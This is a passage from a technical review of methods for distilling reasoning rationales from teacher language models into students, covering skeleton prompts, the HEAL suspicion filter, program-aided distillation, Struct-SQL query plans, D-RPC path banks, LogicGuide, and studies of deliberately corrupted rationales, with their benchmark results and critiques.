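The teacher then writes one paragraph per step. The paragraph for step 3 multiplies 11 by 15 and gets 165, and the one for step 4 subtracts 16 and gets 149. A summary such as "subtract 16 from 165" would break the rules. The teacher can't easily open with "the answer is 149, because", since the first paragraph has to be about what the question asks for.

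*Reasoning Scaffolding* describes a related method that turns the teacher's reasoning into a sequence of signals, such as "contrast" and "addition", that label how one step relates to the next. Peng and colleagues' types instead label what each step does.

In the earlier table, the skeleton lowered all three scores, but the rationales still depended on the answer far more than those written without the answer. The skeleton removed about 40% of the excess word overlap, 30% of the excess steering and 22% of the excess recoverability, where the excess is the amount above the answer-blind score. On Qwen3-8B, all three scores were also lower than with the neutral prompt.

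Peng and colleagues ruled out length and topic drift as explanations for the drop. The skeleton rationales were on average only 23 tokens shorter than the neutral ones, too little to account for it. A language model classified 98.9% of the skeleton rationales as leading toward the same kind of reply as the reference, compared with 99.6% of the neutral ones.

### What the skeleton can still leak

The answer stays in the teacher's prompt while it writes both the skeleton and the rationale. Peng and colleagues derived a limit on how much the skeleton $S$ can reveal about the answer:

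$$I(A; S \mid Q) \;\le\; I(A; N \mid Q) + \mathbb{E}\Big[N \log_2 8 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon_i\Big]$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, $N$ is the number of steps, and $\epsilon_i$ is the maximum number of bits that the summary of step $i$ reveals. With eight possible types, each type can carry up to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

Ten steps could therefore carry 30 bits in their types alone. That is little compared with a long reply, but a yes-or-no answer takes 1 bit and an AIME answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, takes about 10, so the limit doesn't prevent the step types from encoding a short answer. A real skeleton would rarely encode an answer this way, but its summaries could easily reveal one. In the question about whether the fuchsia dog leash was turquoise, the step "confirm that the two colours differ" contains no value but still shows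 that the answer is "no".

The limit also applies only to the skeleton. When the teacher writes the rationale, it has access to the answer again, and the mathematics does not restrict what it writes, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Hiding the answer after the skeleton is finished would show how much leaks at that stage, but they did not report this experiment. It would not be hard to run, because their code page, *SSR* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), includes the generation prompts and links to 16,000 of the skeleton-guided rationales.

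Instead they kept the question, swapped the answer in the prompt, and measured how much the rationale changed. On a scale where 1 means no content words stayed the same, the change was 0.90 with the neutral prompt and 0.86 with the skeleton. The skeleton made only a small difference, so what the teacher writes may still depend heavily on the answer. But two rationales for the same answer would also differ, and without knowing by how much, the absolute figures are hard to interpret.

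The timing of the leak is more worrying, because the skeleton rationales gave away more early on. A quarter of the way through, they had made the reply more predictable by 0.037 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for the neutral rationales. By the end the order had reversed, with 0.111 for the skeleton rationales and 0.141 for the neutral ones. Lee and colleagues found that revealing the answer early caused most of the harm to student models in mathematics. The early leak here may be less harmful, because an opening plan can reveal the general shape of a reply without revealing its content, but the scores don't measure the two separately.

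Peng and colleagues describe three ways the method can fail. If the skeleton is too vague, the teacher has no guidance and relies on the answer instead. If it is too detailed, it leaks the answer. For some questions, the right sequence of steps depends on the answer, so even a list of step types reveals something about it.

They also found that a stricter format can be worse. In one variant, the teacher had to fill in typed fields, which a program turned into paragraphs. Word overlap fell, but steering and recoverability rose compared with a version that described the structure in ordinary language. More than half of the paragraphs were only one sentence long, compared with 2% in the ordinary-language version, because the teacher tended to use each field to justify one action instead of continuing an argument.

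### Students trained on skeleton-guided rationales

For the training experiments, the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote rationales for 100,000 requests under each prompt. Prompting alone was not reliable, since models sometimes left out the step types or put results into the skeleton. Peng and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a teacher for the task. Qwen3-Max wrote example rationales, and Qwen3-235B split them into steps, labelled each one and removed the values from the summaries. A copy of Qwen3-235B then trained on these examples with the loss

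$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(S \mid Q, A) - \log p(R \mid Q, A, S)$$

and wrote 100,000 new rationales for the students. An appendix to the paper describes this as the student's loss, but a student answering a new question has no $A$ to read, so it only makes sense for the teacher.

The table shows scores for Qwen3-8B as the student model. The first four tests resemble the training data. ArenaHard consists of difficult open-ended requests, EQ-Bench of emotional situations, IFEval of instructions that a program can check, and MultiChallenge of long conversations. GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025 test science and mathematics, which the training data hardly covered.

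| Training rationales | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench | IFEval | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 77.5 | 81.2 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 78.3 | 81.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
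| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Training on the fine-tuned teacher's rationales gave one student its best score on every test, and gave three other students their best scores on the four tests that resemble the training data. Rationales that hid the answer slightly raised Qwen3-8B's scores on three of those four tests and lowered its score only on MultiChallenge, where they lowered the scores of all four students.

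All the trained versions of Qwen3-8B did worse than the untrained model in science and mathematics. On AIME, training on the neutral rationales cut accuracy by more than half, and the best skeleton rationales recovered about 30% of the loss. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the lack of competition mathematics in the training data. Short rationales are another possible cause. The skeleton-guided rationales that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote averaged only about 350 tokens, and if the larger teacher's were similarly short, the students may have learned to stop thinking too soon. The comparison does not include a student trained on answer-blind rationales for the same requests, which would show how much of the loss comes from the teacher seeing the answer.

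It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the skeleton itself. The skeleton prompt is far longer than the neutral one and asks for criteria, alternatives and checks, which could improve a rationale in any format. The fine-tuned teacher had also learned from Qwen3-Max's reasoning. The researchers removed one component at a time to find out what mattered:

| Version | ArenaHard | GPQA-Diamond |
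|---|---|---|
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Without the step types | 55.8 | 54.2 |
| Without the summaries | 53.4 | 52.8 |
| Skeleton and rationale written together | 52.2 | 51.6 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 49.5 |

Finishing the skeleton (the sequence of step types) before starting the rationale mattered most. When the teacher interleaved the two, the student's advantage on ArenaHard fell from 8.7 points to 1.4. If the interleaved version used the same fine-tuning examples, Qwen3-Max's influence can't explain much of the 8.7-point gain.

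The step types contributed less than the summaries. With types alone, the student was only 2.6 points ahead of the neutral student. So most of the benefit seems to come from the written plan in the summaries, which is also the part of the skeleton that can most easily leak the answer.

### Scoring each step for suspicion

A statistical filter checks the finished rationale for signs of rationalization and leaves its form free. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) built one for competition mathematics, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and 919 older AIME problems. The teacher tried each problem 30 times. If fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, it tried again with the answer in view. If at most one had succeeded, the researchers also repaired some of the failed attempts. They found the step in the first third of an attempt where the teacher's uncertainty rose most, cut the attempt off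 just before that step, and had the teacher continue from there with the answer in view.

Their filter gives every step of the resulting rationales a suspicion ratio:

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}$$

The perplexity (PPL) in the numerator is high when the teacher, without seeing the answer, assigns step $s_t$ a low probability. The denominator is the negative log-probability of the correct answer $a$ after the step, plus a small constant $\epsilon$ of 0.01. A step with a perplexity of 3 has a ratio of about 1.5 if the answer's negative log-probability is 2 after it. A step with a perplexity of 12 that lowers this value to 0.05 has a ratio of 200. Like a step copied from a known answer, the second step is hard to predict without the answer and makes the answer very likely.

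Each rationale's score is the highest peak among its steps, excluding the last two because they usually state the answer legitimately. The filter discards the worst-scoring fifth of rationales. Zhang and colleagues chose that share by testing several on 500 hard problems.

The filter can also flag legitimate steps, because the denominator depends on how certain the answer is after a step, not on how much the step changed that certainty. For example, an ordinary check with a perplexity of 2 could have a ratio of 100 if it comes after the solution has reached the answer.

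The main student was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its accuracy, in percent, fell on every test when the researchers removed part of the method:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.0 | 40.4 | 90.6 | 62.3 | 47.2 |
| Without the filter | 42.1 | 36.5 | 88.5 | 58.1 | 45.6 |
| Without the repaired attempts | 42.3 | 35.4 | 89.6 | 58.4 | 46.3 |
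| All data at once, instead of in three stages | 43.3 | 36.5 | 88.7 | 58.5 | 46.4 |
| Only correct unaided attempts | 32.9 | 29.8 | 87.1 | 54.1 | 42.8 |

The filter appears to add 12 points on AIME 2024, but that is fewer than four of the 30 problems. The reported error margins cover only repeated sampling from a trained student, not repeated training. Discarding a random fifth of the same rationales would have been a useful control. The results on the larger tests are more reassuring because scores drop on all of them without the filter, though by less.

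Even without the filter, this student did better than one trained only on correct unaided attempts. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, however, adding rationales written with the answer shown for unsolved problems made the student worse. Their student was a copy of its teacher, whereas this one was much weaker than its teacher and had more to learn from the extra problems. Training this student in three stages, from unaided solutions to repaired ones, may also have helped.

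Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge samples of 30 rationales. It found invalid reasoning or a shortcut in 8 of the repaired attempts before filtering and 3 afterwards. It found the same problems in 17 of the discarded rationales and judged the other 13 acceptable, so the filter removes bad rationales much more often than chance would but also removes many acceptable ones.

The improvement in the repaired attempts may be partly luck. If 17 in 30 of the discarded fifth were bad, removing them would reduce a rate of 8 in 30 to about 6 in 30, not 3. But the discarded sample was not limited to repaired attempts, so the filter may have worked better on those than on the rest.

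### Shortcuts that could get past both

A skeleton can prevent a teacher from opening with the answer, but it can't ensure that the teacher carries out the steps honestly. In a "calculate the ratio" step, a teacher that already knows what the ratio should be can force the calculation to produce it, as Mendes and colleagues' teacher often did. The step would still have the right type and position, and a student trained on it would learn that a calculation may be made to give whatever result is needed.

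The suspicion ratio might catch that step if the result appears suddenly. It would probably miss a teacher that moves towards the answer over many small, unsurprising steps, and it doesn't cover the last two steps. It also discards a fifth of the rationales regardless of how many are bad.

Neither method was designed for a shortcut that the teacher uses without seeing the answer. Suppose a teacher tends to answer "no" whenever a question contains the word "only". Its skeleton could include the step "evaluate: check whether the claim is too strong", which looks like sensible reasoning and follows every rule. The suspicion ratio uses the teacher's own perplexity, which is unlikely to be high for text that reflects its own shortcut, so the numerator stays low where the teacher relies on the shortcut most. Computing the perplexity with a different model might help, as long as that model doesn't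 use the same shortcut.

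## Programs, query plans and reusable reasoning paths as constraints on the teacher

A skeleton of step types still leaves the steps in ordinary language, which a computer can't easily check. Three other methods impose stricter formats. PaD has the teacher write a program, Struct-SQL has it plan a database query, and D-RPC has it follow one of a limited set of solution outlines. None of the three shows the teacher the correct answer beforehand, so it has no given answer to rationalize.

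### Programs that have to run

*PaD*, short for program-aided distillation (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2023), used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to solve the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The prompt contained four worked examples, each a short Python function that names the quantities in the question, combines them and returns a result. The researchers ran every program the teacher wrote and discarded those that crashed or returned a wrong number. One pass over the problems left about 5,900 programs, and eight passes with different worked examples left 45,981.

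The students were three sizes of CodeT5, a model pre-trained on code. At test time, the student wrote a program and the interpreter computed the answer. The table compares students of the same teacher after one pass, in percent. SVAMP is a set of simple word problems that other researchers made in 2021 by varying existing problems, to catch models that rely on surface cues.

| Student (parameters) | GSM8K, free-form | GSM8K, programs | SVAMP, free-form | SVAMP, programs |
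|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 9.7 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 21.3 |
| 220 million | 11.0 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 33.2 |
| 770 million | 13.5 | 21.7 | 18.6 | 36.7 |

Students trained on programs did better throughout, but the format was not the only difference. An interpreter did the arithmetic for them, while the students trained on free-form rationales had to do their own. CodeT5's pre-training on code also favours programs. The free-form set had about 7,400 examples, roughly one per problem, so apparently nobody had removed the rationales with wrong answers, even though a rationale's final number is as easy to check as a program's output.

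Training on more programs from the same teacher raised the smallest student's accuracy on GSM8K from 13.0% to 30.6%. The full method reached 32.2%. It also trains the student to repair programs with inserted bugs, and ranks candidate lines while the student writes. Zhu and colleagues call this ranking "step-by-step verification", but it scores lines by how similar they are in meaning to the question, so a wrong line can score well if it is on topic.

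The SVAMP scores are the closest the paper comes to an out-of-distribution test. SVAMP consists of variations on problems from ASDiv. With the full method, the largest student scored 52.5% on ASDiv and 51.0% on SVAMP, so the variations hardly seem to have hurt it. But ASDiv also contains harder problems, which could lower the student's ASDiv score and hide a drop, and the paper gives no ASDiv score for a free-form student of the same teacher.

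### A right number from a wrong rule

A program can be checked in three ways. A form check tests whether it has the required shape, for instance whether it runs. A result check compares its final answer with the correct one. A step check tests whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps. PaD's filter checks only form and result. Zhu and colleagues justify this by assuming that a program with a wrong step never returns the right answer.

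It is easy to invent a counterexample. A flower bed is 3 metres wide and 6 metres long, and the question is how many metres of fencing go around it. The teacher writes:

```
def solution():
    width = 3
    length = 6
    fencing = width * length
    return fencing
```

The program runs and returns 18, which is the correct perimeter, 2 × (3 + 6), but the program has computed the area, 3 × 6. It passes the filter, and the student gets an example in which a question about fencing is answered by multiplying the side lengths.

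Changing a number exposes the mistake. If the bed is 4 metres wide, the fence should be 20 metres long, but the program returns 24. Rerunning a program takes almost no computation, whereas a free-form rationale would have to be written again. It is harder to know the right answer for the new numbers. PaD's eight passes produce up to eight programs for each problem, so without a known answer one could run them all on the new numbers and inspect the problems on which they disagree. This would miss a mistake that every program makes.

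Among rectangles with whole-number sides, only 3 by 6 and 4 by 4 have an area equal to their perimeter, so checking the result would catch most programs that confuse the two. A wrong program reaches the right answer by luck far more often when there are only a few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions.

A more worrying shortcut cannot be detected from the program. Suppose a teacher adds whenever a question contains the word "total", and addition is right for 80 of 100 such questions. For those 80, it writes the same program a careful solver would. The program passes all three checks and still works when the numbers change. Only changing the question, such as using "total" where the problem calls for subtraction, would reveal the shortcut.

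The result check then makes the problem worse by discarding the other 20 questions. "Total" goes with addition in every remaining example, so the filter has turned the teacher's shortcut into an artifact of the data. A teacher that solved all 100 questions would have given the student 20 counterexamples. Comparing a biased teacher with a control teacher only on questions both answer correctly would not reveal this effect, because that restriction removes the same 20 questions from the control data.

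### Reasoning in the form of a query plan

In *Knowledge Distillation with Structured Chain-of-Thought for Text-to-SQL*, Thaker and Bresler (2026) trained small models to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. In their method, Struct-SQL, the teacher first writes a query plan, the list of operations a database would carry out. For a question about the most popular movie, its release year and its director, the plan is to open the table of movies, find the row with the highest popularity, store that movie's identifier, and use it to look up the title, year and director.

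The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o and the questions came from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. The researchers kept an example only if the query ran and returned the correct result, and continued until they had 1,000 examples spread over four levels of complexity. They built a second set with the same procedure but free-form rationales. The main student was Qwen3-4B, and the test was BIRD's Mini-Dev set of 500 questions:

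| Training | Prompt at test time | Correct results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Query plan | 17.0 |
| Human-written queries, no reasoning | Query plan | 34.3 |
| Free-form rationales | Free-form | 36.9 |
| Free-form rationales | Query plan | 29.2 |
| Query plans | Query plan | 45.0 |
| GPT-4o, the teacher | Query plan | 53.6 |

The student trained on query plans scored 8.1 points higher than the one trained on free-form rationales. The prompt alone does not explain the gain, because the student trained on free-form rationales scored almost 8 points lower when prompted for a plan. That drop also casts doubt on the second row, because the student trained on human-written queries had learned from a plain instruction but was tested with the plan prompt. With Mistral 7B as the student, training on query plans gave a score of 29.3%, compared with 25.1% for free-form rationales.

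Most of the gain, 6.2 of the 8.1 points, came from fewer failures to produce a query that runs. The share of queries that would not run fell from 21.2% to 16.8%, mainly because the query-plan student invented fewer column names, and cases with no query at all fell from 2.2% to 0.4%. Queries that ran but returned wrong values, the errors closest to a wrong rule, rose slightly from 18.2% to 19.6%. The free-form student was also better at queries that join several tables, and it got 27.5% of the hardest questions right, compared with 25.5% for the query-plan student.

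Struct-SQL therefore taught students to write valid queries, but there is little sign that it taught them better rules. The plans' structure may not have caused the improvement. The plans made the student's output 3.6 times as long, and Thaker and Bresler did not train a student to write free-form rationales of similar length. Any longer rationale might give a student more chance to go over the tables and columns before it writes the query.

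Thaker and Bresler cite earlier work for the view that free-form rationales often lead small models to learn spurious correlations, but their experiments do not test whether query plans prevent this. They acknowledge that their filter skews the training data toward problems the teacher can solve, which is how the "total" shortcut would pass the filter.

Their result check has a similar weakness to the fencing program. Queries for people aged 34 or over and for people over 34 return the same rows if nobody in the database is exactly 34. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) introduces what amounts to a changed-number test for SQL. Zhong and colleagues made small alterations to each correct query, about 94 on average, and generated random databases until the altered queries gave different results from the original. A single database failed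 to distinguish about 5% of the altered queries from the correct ones, while 1,000 databases distinguished more than 99%. They used the method to grade models, but it could also filter a teacher's queries before training.

A stricter comparison still depends on the quality of the reference query. *SpotIt* (2025) describes a tool that uses formal verification to search for a database on which two queries return different results. The tool found wrong queries that ordinary tests had accepted, but many of the mismatches came from faulty reference queries or ambiguous questions.

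*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in Mini-Dev, the set used for Struct-SQL's main results. One question is about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, some moved up or down nine places in the ranking. Struct-SQL scored both of its students against the same faulty references, so the gain from query plans may well remain after correction, though its size could change. If BIRD's training questions have similar errors, the filter kept some queries because they repeated a mistake in the reference and discarded others because they avoided it.

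### A bank of reusable paths

D-RPC, from *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different problem, which is that teachers solve similar questions in different ways. For example, one question might ask how far Tom drives in 4 hours if he drives 60 miles in 1.5 hours, and another might ask how many widgets a factory makes in 8 hours if it makes 150 in 5 hours. Left to itself, a teacher might compute a speed for the first and set up a proportion for the second. D-RPC is meant to make the teacher use one outline for both, "compute the unit rate, then multiply by the count".

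A path here is a reusable outline of reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 first labels every training question with a category, such as arithmetic, and an intent, such as computing a unit rate. It then solves 5% of the questions and writes a path for each one it solves. A clustering program merges similar intents, and a bank stores the paths under the merged labels.

For every training question, a search program finds the paths closest in meaning to the question. The teacher follows one of these paths, or adjusts one if none fits, and writes the full rationale. When it reaches a correct answer by a new path, that path can be added to the bank. The student learns to write the path, the rationale and the answer, and has no access to the bank at test time. The rationales are not filtered for correctness, and about a quarter of those for MATH, a set of competition problems, end in a wrong answer.

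The students were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B, tested on five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. D-RPC had the best average for both, with 73.8% for Llama and 73.2% for Qwen, compared with 70.2% and 68.1% for the best of the other distillation methods. Yang and colleagues also ran controls that kept D-RPC's prompt and output format but removed the paths or drew them at random. The scores from these controls, in percent, change how the averages should be interpreted. AQUA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

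| Training rationales | AQUA, Llama | AQUA, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, up to six sentences | 64.0 | 59.9 | 41.6 | 49.2 |
| Free choice of steps | 60.4 | 63.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 |
| D-RPC format, no paths | 66.5 | 72.2 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
| D-RPC format, random paths | 65.8 | 73.9 | 48.9 | 60.1 |
| D-RPC | 67.5 | 74.8 | 48.8 | 59.7 |

The bank produced no measurable gain on MATH. On AQUA it added 1.0 and 2.5 points over the version without paths, but AQUA has only 254 test questions, so 2.5 points is about six questions. Without the bank, D-RPC kept almost all of its advantage over free choice of steps. That advantage may come from the prompts, since D-RPC's prompt specifies a detailed explanation with as many sub-steps as necessary, while the prompts for the first two rows specify brevity.

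The bank made the rationales more uniform. In about 9,600 MATH rationales, the teacher used 868 different paths with the bank and 5,210 without it. Accuracy did not change despite this sixfold drop in variety, which is fairly good evidence that variety was not the problem for these students.

Yang and colleagues also derive a trade-off between the size of the bank and how well it covers the questions. Leaving out a smaller term, they show that

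$$\text{gap} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{2\tau M N}{n}}, \qquad M = \ln K + H_R + H_A + \varepsilon$$

The gap is how much worse the student predicts the teacher's text on new questions than on the training questions. $K$ is the number of paths in the bank, $H_R$ is the remaining uncertainty about the rationale once the path is known, and $H_A$ is the uncertainty about the answer once the path and rationale are both known. $n$ is the number of training examples, $\tau$ is the largest possible loss on one example, and $N$ grows with the student's loss on the teacher's text before training. A smaller bank lowers $\ln K$, but Yang and colleagues expect it to raise $\varepsilon$ because some questions will have no suitable path. However, $\varepsilon$ is defined only as the amount by which the training loss exceeds the other terms in $M$, and the proof does not link it to how well the bank covers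 the questions.

The effect of $K$ is also small. Going from 49 paths to 145 raises $\ln K$ by 1.1, while a 200-token rationale with an uncertainty of 0.3 per token, roughly the loss that the trained students reached, would contribute 60 to $H_R$. In the experiment, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 84.3% with 75 paths and stayed between 82.9% and 83.3% with 49, 97, 119 and 145. Repeated runs with the same random seed varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so the peak may be noise.

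The bound also concerns how well a student imitates its teacher, which is a poor guide to accuracy. On AQUA, the Qwen student with free choice of steps predicted its teacher's text on new questions better than the D-RPC student did, but it answered 63.0% of questions correctly, compared with 74.0% for the D-RPC student.

### When the wording selects the path

A uniform format can become a cue. D-RPC chooses paths by the wording of the question, and the student has to write the path before it does any calculation. The bank reuses the same paths to make them easier to predict, but this also makes it easier for the student to learn a link between a phrase in the question and a path.

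For example, suppose five painters finish a hall in 6 hours, and the question is how long ten painters would take. The wording resembles that of the widget question, which also gives a number of things, a number of hours and a new number. A student that has learned to respond to such wording with "compute the unit rate, then multiply by the count" would divide 6 by 5, multiply by 10 and get 12 hours, but the right answer is 3 hours. GPT-5.1 would probably correct the path when it did not fit, but the student's training data may contain few such corrections.

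Yang and colleagues already have most of what they need to test this. Their students trained with random paths saw a weaker link between wording and path, so they could compare these students with the D-RPC students on pairs of questions that sound alike but need different methods. If the D-RPC students did worse than the random-path students only on the question in each pair that breaks the usual pattern, the format would have created a shortcut. The existing scores cannot settle this because the wording of ordinary test questions usually points to the right method.

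### The best evidence for structure

PaD, D-RPC and Struct-SQL report accuracy, and Struct-SQL also breaks down errors, but none of them measured how much a student relies on shortcuts. The best evidence for structure comes from experiments in which models trained on their own rationales and a program checked the individual steps.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) introduces a tool called LogicGuide. The model translates the assumptions of a logic puzzle into formal statements. Whenever it is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem prover lists the inferences that are valid at that point, and the model has to choose one. The puzzles have true-or-false answers, so a model that reasons badly still gets about half of them right.

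Training Meta's LLaMA 13B on all of its own free-form rationales that reached a right answer brought no meaningful improvement. Training it on all of its LogicGuide solutions with a right answer raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, although in some of these the model had reasoned formally for a few steps and then guessed. Training it only on the LogicGuide solutions whose conclusion the prover had certified raised accuracy to as much as 86%. The last two training sets used the same format, so the extra gain came from the stricter check.

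LogicGuide also reduced a shortcut that Poesia and colleagues measured directly: people and language models tend to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable. For example, "some librarians are happy people" and "some happy people are healthy people" do not imply that some librarians are healthy, but that conclusion sounds reasonable. When all the conclusions were believable, models without LogicGuide called nearly every argument valid and scored close to chance, while GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with LogicGuide scored nearly perfectly. But these models had LogicGuide during the test, and Poesia and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on rationales written with LogicGuide would avoid the shortcut without it.

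Some of the benefit lasted without the tool. GPT-3.5 scored 52.5% on reading and logic questions from real exams before training, 58.3% after training on 120 free-form solutions, and 65% after training on 120 of its own LogicGuide solutions.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) used a simpler step check for arithmetic. A program recalculates the sums in each solution, looks for quantities that change without explanation, and rejects impossible values such as a negative number of people. It rejected 34% of the solutions with the right answer. After five rounds of self-training on GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 80.5% to 91.0% with this filter, and to 85.8% with a result check alone.

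That gain may not come entirely from better reasoning. The untrained model scored only 45.5% on MATH-500, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 96.0% for a Qwen3 model of the same size. Zhang limited the model's output to 2,048 tokens, so it probably hit the limit on many problems, and the stricter filter may have favoured shorter solutions.

Neither step check tests whether a solution uses the right rule. The fencing program would pass Zhang's filter, since 3 times 6 is 18 and the program contains nothing impossible. LogicGuide guarantees that a conclusion follows from the model's formal version of the problem, but not that this version matches the question. This seldom mattered in the puzzles, where only 1.6% of solutions formally derived a wrong answer, but word problems are easier to formalize incorrectly.

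Step checks also don't address cues in the question. For the self-training experiment, Poesia and colleagues used puzzles with added distractor rules instead of ProofWriter, another set of logic puzzles, because ProofWriter's questions contain shortcuts that let a model guess the answer, and models quickly learn these during fine-tuning. ProofWriter would have been more informative for a study of shortcuts. One could train one student on certified ProofWriter solutions and another on uncertified ones with the same answers, then test both on puzzles with the shortcuts removed.

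## Rationales with wrong content that still teach

A step check discards any rationale that contains a false step, on the assumption that false steps harm the student. Several groups have tested this assumption by damaging rationales on purpose, and found that students often learned almost as much from them as from sound ones, though this depended on the kind of damage.

### Random digits and shuffled steps

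Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, started with 4,618 long rationales that Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for mathematics problems, all with the right answer. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. To damage the content, the researchers replaced digits at random, which can produce lines such as "1+1=3", or removed phrases such as "wait" that mark a change of mind. To damage the structure, they had another model cut each rationale into steps. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems.

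The table shows the student's average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics tests. The numbers in brackets are the share of digits, phrases or steps that were changed. The student scored 54.2 before training and 66.3 after training on the intact rationales.

| Change | Smallest share | Larger share | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits randomized | 64.5 (20%) | 62.0 (70%) | 2.7 |
| Phrases removed | 62.3 (20%) | 65.9 (50%) | 63.0 |
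| Steps shuffled | 62.3 (33%) | 57.2 (67%) | 56.1 |
| Steps deleted | 62.3 (33%) | 53.5 (67%) | 49.5 |
| Steps replaced | 63.7 (33%) | 52.0 (67%) | 44.5 |

Randomizing half of the digits gave a score of 64.2, and training on the same number of rationales with wrong final answers gave 63.1. Differences of 2 or 3 points mean little here, since removing a fifth of the phrases appeared to do more harm than removing all of them. Three AIME problems account for most of the loss from wrong answers.

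The collapse to 2.7% when every digit is random shows that Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that structure matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The collapse may come so late because the right digit remains the most likely one even when most digits are replaced. If 70% of the digits are replaced at random, the original digit still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, while each of the other nine appears 7% of the time, so the right digit is still the best prediction by a wide margin. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the student can learn nothing from them. Replacing steps with steps from other problems changes the content as well as the structure, so the two kinds of damage are not fully separate.

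### Rationales that reach the wrong answer

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested wrong answers on more students. They had Qwen3-4B write 16 rationales for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 with the right answer and 25,778 with a wrong one. They trained one copy of each student on each set and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics tests:

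| Student | Untrained | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the other students across these runs and a second set with a different loss function. The results were similar when Google's Gemma 3 wrote the rationales.

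Yu and colleagues' explanation, which they call the behavioural hypothesis, is that long rationales mainly teach a student to break a problem down, keep a derivation going and check it, using knowledge the student already has. To support this, they trained two larger students only on problems the students could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts. These students improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems, so new facts about particular problems can't explain much of the gain.

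However, a rationale with a wrong answer may be mostly right. One problem is to multiply 8/4 by 12/8 and so on up to 2008/2004. The teacher correctly cancels almost everything, but starts one term too late and gets 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong rationales are nearly correct like this, so the result applies more to small slips than to failed reasoning. The set with wrong answers was also 16% larger and must have leaned towards harder problems, which could have hidden some of the harm from the errors.

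A correct final answer is also a poor guide to whether a rationale will help a student model. Every rationale in Lee and colleagues' experiments reached the right answer, but those that stated it early did considerable harm.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

Yu and colleagues also tested students on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of them before training and 34.6% after training on wrong rationales, although none of the rationales it saw ended in the right answer. Training on right answers gave 36.4%. The student had clearly not just memorized wrong answers. One likely reason is that a teacher's failed attempts at a problem go wrong in different places, so no single error is repeated often enough to learn.

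A shortcut is a different kind of error because it goes wrong the same way each time. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on misconceptions, which are wrong rules applied consistently to certain types of problem. Base models needed 2,000 correct examples per problem type to reach 90% accuracy. Many misconceptions took far fewer examples to learn, though some took more. Training on misconceptions alone also lowered accuracy on problems where they did not apply. Mixing in correct examples fixed this, but the model still used the misconceptions where they did apply.

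These results suggest that a student can ignore a teacher's random errors and still learn a wrong rule that the teacher follows consistently. The experiments with random digits and wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that students won't inherit shortcuts.

### Right answers after wrong steps

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) kept the answers correct and made only the steps wrong. They generated the rationales with fixed rules instead of a teacher model, so they could check each step. In one example, the question is where a man worked while he was also employed at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The correct rationale contains the question type ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The wrong rationale contains a different question type and an irrelevant job, but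 it is still followed by the correct answer, the museum.

The table gives the accuracy of the final answers, in percent, on questions about overlapping events (CoTemp QA), real search queries (MARCO) and short made-up stories (bAbI):

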